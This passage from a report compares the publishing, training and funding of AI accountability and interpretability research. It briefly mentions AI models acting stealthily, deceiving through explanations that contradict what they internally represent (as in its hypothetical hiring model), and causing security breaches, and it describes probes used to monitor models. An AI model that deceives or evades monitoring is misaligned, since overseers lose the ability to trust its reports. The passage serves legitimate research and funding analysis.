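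Few of these requests conflict, and a long enough paper could meet them all, but space is limited. The workshop's reviewers want more experiments, while FAccT's reviewers want legal analysis and an account of how employers use the tool. The team could put one half in an appendix, but neither FAccT nor the 2024 workshop required reviewers to read appendices. It is easier to write two papers, one for each audience, but then neither audience sees the whole argument.

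### Work that skips conferences

Much research on model internals is published outside conferences. Olah and colleagues published the first circuits essays in *Distill*, a journal. Wiegreffe (2024) dates the move to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series on a website run by Anthropic, to December 2021. A report on induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, followed in March 2022. A company that publishes on its own site decides when a result is ready and how long the write-up should be.

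The wider field of AI safety has similar publishing habits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that it has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, and that researchers often release their latest work as blog posts and preprints (papers posted online before review). Even the first interpretability workshop was advertised on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, described the event as "a lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy in academia, meaning that the research community formed before it had an academic venue.

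Anyone can read this work for free. But a legal scholar writing about automated hiring for a journal that expects peer-reviewed sources will search databases of journals and proceedings, where a report on a company's website probably won't come up. If a colleague mentions the report, the scholar still has to decide whether to rest a legal argument on a document that no independent referee has checked, from a company with an interest in making its models look good.

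Some people in AI safety may also discount academic work. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics. One technical student suspected "some prejudice" in the safety community, where people think that much of the good research hasn't come from traditional academia. If the student is right, safety researchers may overlook an audit in FAccT's proceedings, just as the legal scholar overlooks the company's report. This is one student's impression of safety researchers in general, not specifically of those who study internals.

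The gap in formal publication is also closing. Sharkey and colleagues published their list of open problems in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, in September 2025. BlackboxNLP, the older workshop on analysing language models, added a special track this year on whether interpretability results can be reproduced. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, published in July at a leading computational linguistics conference, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability findings themselves need auditing before anyone relies on them in safety work, industry or governance. Their argument is close to an accountability researcher's view of evidence, but the paper appeared at neither FAccT nor AIES.

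### A shared venue

The most direct attempt at a shared venue is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It is meant for the wider AI safety and AI ethics communities, so it bears only indirectly on accountability and internals research. CDAC Network, an IASEAI affiliate, traces the association to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit in November 2024. Its stated mission, according to the Future of Life Institute's grant notice *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), is to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically".

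IASEAI held its second conference in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. DFKI, a German AI research centre, ran a workshop there on interdisciplinary collaboration. Unlike the interpretability workshops, the conference has formal proceedings, so its papers count as publications.

The IASEAI (2026) proceedings mix the two fields. They list 58 items, and the 25 papers on pages 369 to 723 are ordered alphabetically by first author, not grouped by subject. A test of whether advanced models can act stealthily comes just before a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. Roytburg and Miller's study also appears there.

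Internals research is harder to find. Only two of those 25 titles contain "interpretable" or "interpretability", and those papers are about predicting foot complications in diabetic patients and AI in mental health support. None of the 25 titles mentions circuits, activations or probes, though a title may not reveal a paper's method. A conference can evidently cover safety and ethics in one volume without including many people who study the internals of networks.

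Bo and colleagues found that interviewees appreciated venues like IASEAI but felt that the community still leaned towards safety. A governance researcher with more than ten years' experience said that "the safety groups have money and presence". A sociotechnical researcher said that attempts to bring the groups together "didn't quite work this year", and Bo and colleagues call these opportunities superficial.

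These are the views of two people, but they deserve some weight. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through IASEAI itself, so the complaints probably don't come from people hostile to the project. It would also be worth asking researchers who saw the announcement but did not attend. Both complaints are about who attended and what happened at the event, not the call for papers or the reviewing, so no rule about scope can fix them. The sociotechnical researcher held social scientists partly responsible and thought they should approach safety researchers rather than wait for an invitation.

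### What organisers could change alone

Mixed review panels look like the easiest reform. FAccT could add a box to its submission form for papers that use weights or activations, then assign each of them one extra reviewer who has done such work. Its reviewers wrote or owed nearly 2,800 reviews in 2026. If 50 papers qualified, they would add 50 reviews, or less than 2%. Recruiting reviewers with the right experience would be harder than handling the extra load. The 2026 chairs had 640 reviewers, fewer than they had hoped for, and some dropped out partway through.

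The workshops could likewise recruit a few people who audit hiring or lending systems, and name such uses in their calls for papers. In 2025 the Actionable Interpretability workshop let authors present work that ICML had already accepted, without a second review. A workshop could extend that offer to papers from FAccT and AIES, so that internals researchers would see audits they would otherwise miss. Authors would lose nothing by presenting there, since the workshop publishes no proceedings.

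At NeurIPS, authors also declare what type of contribution they are making, such as a proof, a negative result or an approach designed for a specific real-world need. The review form is the same for everyone, but reviewers interpret the criteria according to the type. Other venues could do the same. An interpretability workshop, for example, could then accept a declared accountability paper because it settles a question about a deployed system, even though its method is familiar.

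FAccT's new revision stage could help too. In 2026 the chairs requested revisions to 304 papers and accepted 216 of them after resubmission. Authors had three and a half weeks to revise. In the current round they have from 22 December to 28 January, which is enough time to run the random-direction control on the hiring model, but not to interview recruiters.

A joint track is riskier. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe conferences where different groups talk past one another in parallel sessions, or split a project so that one side handles fairness and the other alignment. A track with its own reviewers and room could easily produce the same separation. They prefer formats that make people confront a disagreement, such as debates or workshops in which each side tests the other's claims.

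Other obstacles are outside the organisers' control. Workshop organisers have to win a slot each year, and ICML warns that this has become significantly harder because there are many more proposals. A workshop on hiring audits and activations would compete with proposals that appeal to far more of ICML's usual audience. Organisers also can't decide which publications a law school or computer science department rewards, make a company submit its reports to referees, or get the team the vendor's adapted version of the hiring model.

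## What surveys and interviews say about training and collaboration

Many researchers never look for a co-author in the other field, and conference rules can't explain why. In a study from August 2026, Bo and colleagues, who also recorded the complaints about IASEAI, surveyed 93 researchers about whom they work with and what stops them from doing research with human subjects, such as interviews, surveys and experiments. The study gives the most direct evidence on how researchers see these obstacles, although few of its questions concern model internals.

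Respondents chose one of four primary areas. The technical area (32 people) covered interpretability, alignment, mathematical proofs, and training or evaluating models. The sociotechnical area (26) covered psychology, social science, empirical work on fairness, and human-computer interaction. Another 25 respondents worked on governance, meaning law, policy and economics, and 10 did normative work, mostly philosophy. Internals researchers would be in the technical group, along with many people who don't study model internals. Accountability researchers would mostly be split between the sociotechnical and governance groups.

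### Who collaborates, and who values research with people

Respondents rated how often they collaborate with each area, from "never" to "always", and technical researchers gave the lowest ratings. Bo and colleagues ranked the answers and compared the groups' average ranks. The gaps between technical researchers and both sociotechnical researchers (Z = -3.57) and governance researchers (Z = -3.45) were about three and a half times as large as chance would typically produce. Sociotechnical and governance researchers did not differ significantly from each other, and the normative group was too small to test.

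A Z score measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size. The ratings are also self-reported, and people may mean different things by "often" or "sometimes". In addition, 77 of the 93 people identified with more than one area, and many people in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data also work across the categories.

Bo and colleagues then described four risks: programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, human extinction, and biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring. For each risk, respondents rated the usefulness of four methods from 1 to 5. Some methods involved people, such as testing whether a transparency feature makes a judge's decisions fairer, while others did not, such as running a model on datasets of social bias.

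For risks that were both serious and current, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher on average than methods that don't. Technical researchers also preferred involving people, but their preference was 0.32 points smaller, at about 0.4 points. Respondents in every area said they would like to do more research with people than they do now. The technical researchers in this sample evidently don't dismiss such work.

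The questionnaire offered mechanistic interpretability as a method only once, for human extinction. It offered no internals method for biased decisions, although a probe on the hiring model would have fitted there. Three members of the research team work in technical AI safety, so they presumably knew of such methods. Bo and colleagues do not report the ratings for the mechanistic interpretability item separately, so their results don't show what accountability researchers think of internals research.

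### Time, money and careers

Respondents also rated how much twelve barriers had affected their ability to do research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about how to do such research | 1.6 | 1.9 |
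| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Preference for leaving it to other disciplines | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubts about whether the methods fit the question | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubts about whether the results are useful or robust | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Difficulty complying with ethics rules | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Concern about acceptance at usual venues | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Concern about career impact | 0.93 | 0.83 |

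Career impact and publication are at the bottom of this table, and technical researchers rated both slightly below the average. This counts against a simple version of the incentives explanation, in which researchers would gladly use the other field's methods but fear for their jobs.

However, lack of time can itself be a career problem. One interviewee described a colleague running a large study with human subjects who wanted to go back to building benchmarks, because a benchmark gives a good result within a few months. The same interviewee said computational work costs under $1,000 per paper. Another interviewee had designed a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, but lost a major grant and couldn't pay the study's estimated cost of $300,000. Someone who needs several papers to get a job would probably feel they didn't have time for the slower method, and might rate lack of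 time as the obstacle in a survey.

In interviews, junior researchers described how advisers and colleagues influenced their choice of research. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another student's mentors opposed working with human subjects. A woman in a theoretical group avoided such studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research. These students depend on a few senior people for supervision, references and introductions, so one adviser's preferences can determine what they learn.

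An average can hide this kind of pressure when only a minority of respondents feel it strongly. If 31 in 100 respondents chose 3 for career impact and everyone else chose 0, the average would be 0.93, the same average Bo and colleagues found. Only 27 of the 93 respondents were students working in academia, and Bo and colleagues reported ratings by discipline, not by seniority. Some respondents may also have reported this pressure under a different item, which combined "collaborators or advisors."

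Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through IASEAI, so their respondents probably collaborate more than most researchers. Only seven worked in industry, where much internals research takes place. Ten of the 17 interviewees had done research with people or something close to it. Bo and colleagues argue that sceptics of such research are underrepresented, and that the real differences between disciplines are therefore larger. That seems plausible for the preference ratings. But people who gave up on working across fields because of career worries are probably missing too, which would make the career ratings too low.

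The barriers may also differ for collaboration between accountability researchers and those who study model internals. An auditor who wants to study a model's activations needs no human participants and may need little money, but would still need time and a willing collaborator, who can be hard to find. A philosopher told Bo and colleagues that it "is not easy" to connect experts in human-centred AI with the people interested in it.

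### Doctorates and fellowships

Many accountability researchers train through a doctorate in law, social science or human-computer interaction. They learn to read case law, interview people or run experiments with users, and they learn what counts as a good argument in their discipline. They usually need an ethics board's approval before studying people. A thesis on who must answer for a biased hiring tool can succeed without any work on a model's activations, and a supervisor who has never trained a probe is unlikely to suggest one.

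Internals researchers often have doctorates too, especially in natural language processing. But AI safety organisations have built a much shorter route, in which people learn by doing a project under a mentor. One of the largest programmes, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its *Summer 2026* cohort. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week programme that ended on 4 December. Fellows could expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, along with workshops, seminars and help from a research manager. Those who did well could apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months.

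Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, trains researchers to study model internals through a MATS stream. His call for applications for early 2026, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, asked candidates to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem and write up what they had learned. He planned to invite about 32 of them to five weeks of online preparation, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight would then spend 12 weeks writing a paper, and each pair would get an hour and a half of supervision a week. In an earlier cohort, five of the eight had little interpretability experience when they started.

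AI companies run similar programmes. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 for four-month projects, some of them on interpretability. Its researchers pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with a mentor. Applicants don't need a doctorate, but Anthropic gives physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and "other quantitative backgrounds" as examples of successful fellows' backgrounds. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists a separate track for economics and policy.

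Others start with a course, such as ARENA, a five-week programme in London that taught 26 people in May and June 2026. One week covered transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and mechanistic interpretability. Participants learned to trace circuits, train linear probes and change a model's activations while it runs. An internals researcher would need these methods for the hiring model. Twelve of the 26 had or were working towards a doctorate, and participants' fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, so the course can teach researchers from other disciplines.

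The fellowships leave out most of what an accountability doctorate covers. MATS has seven tracks, including policy and governance, but none devoted to research with human subjects or to documenting harm. In its call for the winter 2027 programme, MATS particularly encouraged policy applicants with backgrounds in national security, cybersecurity, US-China relations, biosecurity or nuclear policy. It did not mention employment, discrimination or consumer law. MATS also gives applicants a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, and those who advance in the empirical track may have to take a coding test. Neither test would give a sociologist much chance to show skill at interviewing rejected job applicants.

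Interviewees from non-profits and industry also told Bo and colleagues that their organisations lack a formal ethics review process for studies of people. One policy manager works around this by funding fellowships for university students, whose institutions can provide the oversight.

A lawyer with some programming experience could learn to train a probe within weeks, but learning which experiments are worth running takes longer. Nanda calls this judgement "research taste" and says people acquire it slowly because they get poor feedback on it. An internals researcher can't learn employment law in a few weeks either. To study the hiring model together, each would need to know enough about the other's work to spot a weak claim, but neither would need to retrain.

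### How the AI safety community recruits and what it treats as knowledge

These fellowships belong to a community with its own ways of recruiting people and sharing results. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The groups drew on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good; longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future; and the study of threats to human survival.

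They examined how the community develops through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI safety, and takes a job building language models while reading forum papers on safety in the evenings. At each step the student learns what matters and which sources to trust. In such a community, a forecast or a well-argued forum post can count as a contribution to knowledge.

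ARENA's recruitment fits this description quite well. It selects people partly for how likely they are to work on AI safety and deliberately advertises in "relatively narrow channels", including the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. This is a reasonable way to fill 26 places from 571 applications, but accountability researchers are less likely to see the advertisement.

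Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one community and did not examine AI ethics in the same depth, so their work can't show whether accountability researchers are any less insular. Their account also fits internals researchers in AI safety much better than those in linguistics.

The community's direct response was slight. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, the three comments were about readability and formatting, including one from a reader who couldn't find the main point. The argument gets more serious attention in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which cites Ahmed and colleagues on the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check their claims. Such a rule would help auditors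 who wanted to reuse a probe, but it wouldn't give them a reason to look for one.

Researchers interviewed in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* defend the separate system more fully, mostly by pointing to its speed. Transformer's main funder also supports much of the AI safety field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. These are real advantages, but favouring people one already knows works against anyone from another field.

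The article also lists three reasons that AI safety researchers outside academia gave David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they were too busy, and they didn't know how to write such papers. Fellowships have partly addressed the last problem, a lack of training. Nanda reports that all his recent fellows published at a leading machine-learning conference. Natural language processing researchers still complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. These newcomers are even less likely to come across accountability research, which is further from their own work.

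### What joint training would cost

Bo and colleagues recommend joint supervision, visiting positions, funded rotations and fellowship tracks for research with people. They don't estimate the costs, but existing programmes give a rough idea.

Joint supervision would cost the least money. If a second supervisor met a doctoral student for an hour and a half a week, as Nanda does with each pair, the meetings would take about 60 hours in a 40-week academic year, or 240 hours over four years. A department would have to count those hours as teaching, because otherwise the second supervisor would be giving up time, which respondents said they lacked most.

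A shared course would cost more. ARENA teaches internals methods in one week, after an optional week on the basics of neural networks, and accountability researchers would probably need both. MATS pays its fellows $6,400 a month, or $1,600 a week over a 12-week programme. At that rate, paying 26 participants for two weeks would cost about $83,000, excluding teachers, rooms and computing. The course would also need to be easier than ARENA's, whose participants rated their knowledge of neural networks at 5.7 out of 10 when they arrived. Internals researchers could attend a matching course on audits and discrimination law, which would need very little computing.

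Exchange places are the most expensive option. A 12-week MATS place includes a $19,200 stipend, housing, meals, travel and, for technical projects, a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. Computing could therefore cost $48,000, though a study of a small open-weight model should need far less. An internals researcher who spent the same 12 weeks with a team of auditors would need the stipend and housing but hardly any computing.

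The evidence that such arrangements work is encouraging but indirect. ARENA's participants rated their skill in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and about 6.3 afterwards. They estimated that learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken nearly ten weeks instead of five. Participants were judging their own progress, however, and ARENA had no comparison group. In a 2024 MATS survey, 63% of alumni said they had met a research collaborator through the programme. Sharing an office and meals for three months seems to help people find co-authors, at least when they already want to work on similar problems.

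MATS is about to try something closer to an exchange. Its new residency has a Bridge track for established researchers from neighbouring fields, including policy. Residencies will last 6 to 24 months, and MATS will take up to 30 residents a year across three tracks. The first are due to start in early 2027, so there are no results yet. However, the Bridge track is designed to redirect people towards AI safety. An accountability researcher who joined might learn internals methods and then stop working on accountability, which would not connect the two fields.

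A programme could test this fairly cheaply. If it had 60 suitable applicants for 30 exchange places, it could choose among them by lottery, then compare how many people in each group had written a paper with someone from the other field after two years.

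## Who pays for each kind of research

Places for exchange like these would need a funder that cares about both kinds of work, but most large funders pay mainly for one. It is hard to say how much each kind receives because philanthropists usually publish totals for AI safety, or for AI and society, and seldom list spending on model internals or accountability research separately.

### Funders of internals research

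Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is probably the largest charitable funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit over $1 billion this year, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its giving to all causes, including global health, came to just over $1 billion in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

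Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) gives some idea of how much funding goes to internals research. The funder planned to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas. Seven came under "model transparency", including the use of probes to monitor models and the search for features. An even split would have given those seven about $13 million, but the funder favoured some areas and didn't promise to divide the money equally.

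Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, ran a call for interpretability research that closed on 26 May 2026. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, and the funder described it as a pilot that might lead to a much larger investment. Nine days earlier, Schmidt Sciences had closed a broader call on trustworthy AI, with grants of up to $5 million or more. Some funding also comes from government. Open Philanthropy referred its applicants to three programmes at the UK AI Security Institute, including one for "systemic" AI safety.

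Investors have also funded interpretability. Goodfire, which sells tools for understanding and editing models, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A*. It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Eric Schmidt among the investors. OpenAI has since explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times this summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

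Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also employ interpretability researchers. Their salaries and computing may well cost more than all the grants for internals research, but grant databases don't include this spending.

### Funders of accountability research

The largest recent commitment on the accountability side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. It launched on 14 October 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025), and plans to spend $500 million over five years. The foundations make their own "aligned" grants and also contribute to a pooled fund, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

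The pooled fund announced its first grants on 12 May 2026, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ten organisations received $500,000 each, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The AI Now Institute will use its grant for policy research on who must answer for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. Another grantee, TechEquity, works to hold technology companies accountable for the economic consequences of their products. Some other grants are further from accountability research, such as one to Kinfolk Tech for work on art, technology and memory. The fund also gave $3 million to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society to give communities a say in how AI is used.

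The MacArthur Foundation's own aligned grants show a similar mix. Its *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists $1 million for a network of journalists who investigate AI, $2 million for AI Now's work on national security, and $2 million for a forum on AI and social science at the London School of Economics. Much of the money pays for policy work, journalism and public discussion, and none of the eight grants is described as paying for an audit.

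University researchers in both fields also depend on public research councils, and in the United States that funding has become less predictable. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) said it was terminating awards that no longer matched its priorities, including awards on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. Studies of discrimination by AI systems are close to the latter subject, so accountability researchers were probably at greater risk of losing grants than researchers who study model internals. Meanwhile, NSF is expanding shared computing by setting up a permanent operations centre for the National AI Research Resource, whose pilot has supported over 800 projects since 2024.

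### Comparing the sums

Calls and grant lists are easier to compare than annual totals, because they usually state the size of a single grant.

| Funder and programme | Total | Size of one grant | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, AI safety, 2025 | About $40 million | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | 21 technical areas, seven on model transparency |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability, 2026 | Not stated | $300,000 to $1 million | Detecting and reducing deception by language models |
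| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI, 2026 | Not stated | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | Technical research on risks from advanced AI |
| Ford Foundation and partners, first pooled grants, 2026 | $8 million | $500,000, plus $3 million for AI Civics | Policy, rights, journalism, education |
| MacArthur Foundation, aligned grants | $10 million | $500,000 to $2 million | Policy, journalism, social science |

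A typical project grant is about the same size on both sides. The main differences are that the safety funders give more overall and are more willing to make very large technical grants. Humanity AI's $500 million averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. If a tenth of Coefficient Giving's money went to internals research, that would match Humanity AI's entire average annual spending, including its grants for art and education. This comparison leaves out whatever the ten foundations spend on technology outside Humanity AI.

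Adding up the announcements would count some money more than once. The $18 million that Humanity AI announced in May included $10 million for an open call, which it announced again in September. Adding both of those amounts to MacArthur's $10 million and the original $500 million would give $538 million, but the smaller sums are presumably all part of the $500 million.

The figures also measure different things. Coefficient Giving reports commitments, which a funder may pay out over several years. Goodfire's investors bought shares, and the company can spend their money on sales staff as well as research. Database compilers have to put each grant in a category, and one compiler could reasonably count AI Now's $2 million for national security work as safety while another counts it as ethics.

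### How a call decides which problems are eligible

Suppose the team studying the hiring model wants $500,000 to test how an applicant's sex affects the scores at several employers. The Schmidt Sciences interpretability call offers grants of that size, but the project falls outside its scope. Schmidt Sciences ruled out "general-purpose auditing techniques for AI", studies of societal impact that don't analyse a model's reasoning, and interpretability work with no clear application to deception.

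The team could make the project eligible by asking the model to explain each score. The funder's definition of deception covers cases where a model's statements contradict what it internally represents as true. If the model cited a lack of experience when the applicant's sex had lowered the score, the case would arguably qualify. The project would then study whether the model's explanations are honest. That is worth studying, but a rejected applicant might care more about the rejection itself.

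Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) poses the opposite problem. The $10 million call offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million, and its examples of eligible work include "audit approaches that ensure AI systems work as intended". It gives priority to projects that use open-weight models, which would suit the internals researcher. But the coalition excludes projects that are primarily research, and it wants the people most affected by AI to set the goals and drive the work. The team would need a partner, such as a workers' organisation, to lead the project.

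A single proposal is unlikely to satisfy both funders. Humanity AI invites workers to organise around enforceable standards for AI in the workplace, whereas Schmidt Sciences doesn't allow its grants to pay for lobbying or attempts to influence legislation. The team could apply for both grants and keep separate accounts, using the Schmidt Sciences grant for the probe and the Humanity AI grant for the campaign. It would then have to write two sets of reports, and each funder would see half the project.

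Reviewers' backgrounds also affect what gets funded. In 2025, Open Philanthropy described its research areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Jake Mendel, one of Coefficient Giving's programme officers for technical safety, used to be a research scientist at Apollo Research. He and a colleague also mentor fellows, who help to process proposals and draft parts of future calls, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The fellows consult many outside experts as they write, but whether these include a discrimination lawyer depends on the staff or fellows thinking to ask one.

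Safety funders can also move quickly. Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for 300 words, aimed to reply within two weeks, and aimed to decide about two months after the application. Humanity AI's pooled fund announced its first grants seven months after the coalition launched. The comparison is a little unfair, because the coalition had to hire staff and its members could make their own grants sooner. Even so, a joint team that relied on both funders might have the money to run its experiments well before it could pay anyone to interview job applicants.

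### The argument over company money

The best-known case against company funding is *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla published at AIES in 2021. They compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades paying for academic research while evidence of the harm from smoking accumulated. They argue that funding universities lets a company improve its reputation, influence which questions researchers ask, and find academics whose views already suit it, without having to falsify anything.

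If this applies to internals research, we would expect companies to prefer funding work that improves their products over work that shows who those products harmed. Goodfire's publicity fits that prediction. The company reports that it used interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations, an improvement customers will pay for. But engineers would want to reduce hallucinations whoever paid them, so the example doesn't show that funding changed what anyone studied. Funders other than companies can also narrow a field, as the Schmidt Sciences rules on deception show.

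Defenders of company funding reply that research on the internals of the largest models couldn't exist without it. Companies hold the weights of the strongest models, and experiments on them need expensive computers and engineers. This argument is hard to dispute for closed models, because an outside philanthropist who pays a researcher's salary still can't supply weights that a company refuses to share.

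The reply is weaker for open models. In September, the non-profit research institute Ai2 (2026) described how Goodfire had used Ai2's openly available training tools to trace unwanted behaviour in a model. Schmidt Sciences offers its grantees computing, and the NSF has paid for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets academics remotely run experiments on the internals of large open-weight models. Companies are still involved, however. The National AI Research Resource pilot has more than 25 private-sector partners, and companies train most of the open-weight models that academics study.

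Some accountability researchers distrust company money because of what they have seen. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, now a Humanity AI grantee, after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. People at FAccT have argued about the conference's corporate sponsorship. Funders' priorities can widen this division. The OpenAI Foundation's $50 million People-First AI Fund pays American non-profits to use AI in community services, according to fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for People-First AI Fund (United States)* (2026). Humanity AI, by contrast, won't fund projects that mainly promote the adoption of AI tools.

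It is less clear whether taking company money discredits a researcher among colleagues. Working for a company evidently doesn't exclude a researcher from the debate, since Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of engagement between ethics and safety papers, has posts at both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University. To test the effect of funding fairly, researchers could give referees the same audit with different funding statements and compare their scores.

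### Evidence that funding causes the separation

Funders' calls for proposals are better evidence on this question than Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's analysis of papers, which did not settle it. The calls show that a joint project can be ineligible for both kinds of funding, but they don't show how many researchers wanted to propose one. Funders may be responding to fields that had already separated.

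Some evidence suggests that funding affects what researchers choose to work on. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that it had seen many researchers switch into safety over the previous few years. In Bo and colleagues' survey, lack of funding ranked second among the barriers to research with human subjects. But a researcher might switch because the subject has become more interesting, and a grant may only make the change affordable. Funders could help settle this by tracking applicants they narrowly rejected. If most of them continued the same work with other funding, the wording of calls for proposals would matter less than it seems to.

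### Funders that pay for both

Coefficient Giving has started to fund work on AI's effects on people as well as technical safety. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), Coefficient planned to spend $10 million to $30 million on protecting health and wellbeing as AI advances, especially in low- and middle-income countries. The money could support research and policy work, but this call was separate from those for technical research. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January, was for projects that reduce catastrophic risks. An audit of hiring software would not fit easily under either the wellbeing call or the governance call.

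Schmidt Sciences has come closer to asking for joint teams. In its trustworthy AI call, it preferred proposals from several laboratories working together, although it limited the programme to technical research. It also warned that proposals for new tests often fail because they lack a credible argument for validity, including construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Social scientists who study measurement could help with that, and the eligibility rules don't exclude them.

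The same funder has also encouraged applicants to share leadership between disciplines, though in digital humanities rather than accountability. Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP* (2026) describes the ideal project as having one leader from the humanities and another from AI, and addressing research questions from both fields. The funder expected to make 15 to 25 awards of $100,000 to $800,000 and planned to choose them this summer, so it is too early to judge the results.

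Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's published study had mixed funding from Schmidt Sciences, Carnegie Mellon, and a doctoral centre funded by the UK's public research councils.

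## What each side accepts as evidence

A team with both kinds of funding would still have to agree on what counts as a result. The evidence on this point is mostly methodological argument about what a given test can show. Suppose someone studying the hiring model finds a direction in its activations that tracks applicants' race. An internals researcher would treat it as a hypothesis about how the model computes its scores, while an accountability researcher would treat it as a possible sign of harm, so they would run different tests.

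Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 applicants are white and 1,000 are Black. Of the 200 applications the recruiter reads, 162 come from white applicants and 38 from Black applicants.

### Testing the direction

The internals researcher would start by checking that a probe can predict each applicant's race from the activations. This requires knowing the applicants' race, which CVs rarely state. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes a similar difficulty with loans, where a test for discrimination might need applicants' personal data.

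Suppose the probe classifies 88% of new CVs correctly, in a set with equal numbers from each group, where guessing would give 50%. A probe can also do well by memorising details such as place names, so the researcher adds a control task, randomly labelling each postcode district A or B and training the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If the control probe is right 61% of the time, the difference of 27 percentage points is the original probe's selectivity, as defined in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability.

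As with the probe for applicants' sex, accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses the information, so the researcher removes the direction and scores the CVs again. Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the direction **w** be (3, 4) and one applicant's activations be (5, 5). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 35. Dividing by 25, the sum of the squares of **w**'s entries, gives 1.4. Subtracting 1.4 times **w** from the activations leaves (0.8, −0.6). The probe's total is now zero, as it would be for every applicant after the same step, so the probe can no longer distinguish the groups.

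The hypothetical results below include two comparisons.

| Run on the same 4,000 CVs | White applicants read | Black applicants read | Gap per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
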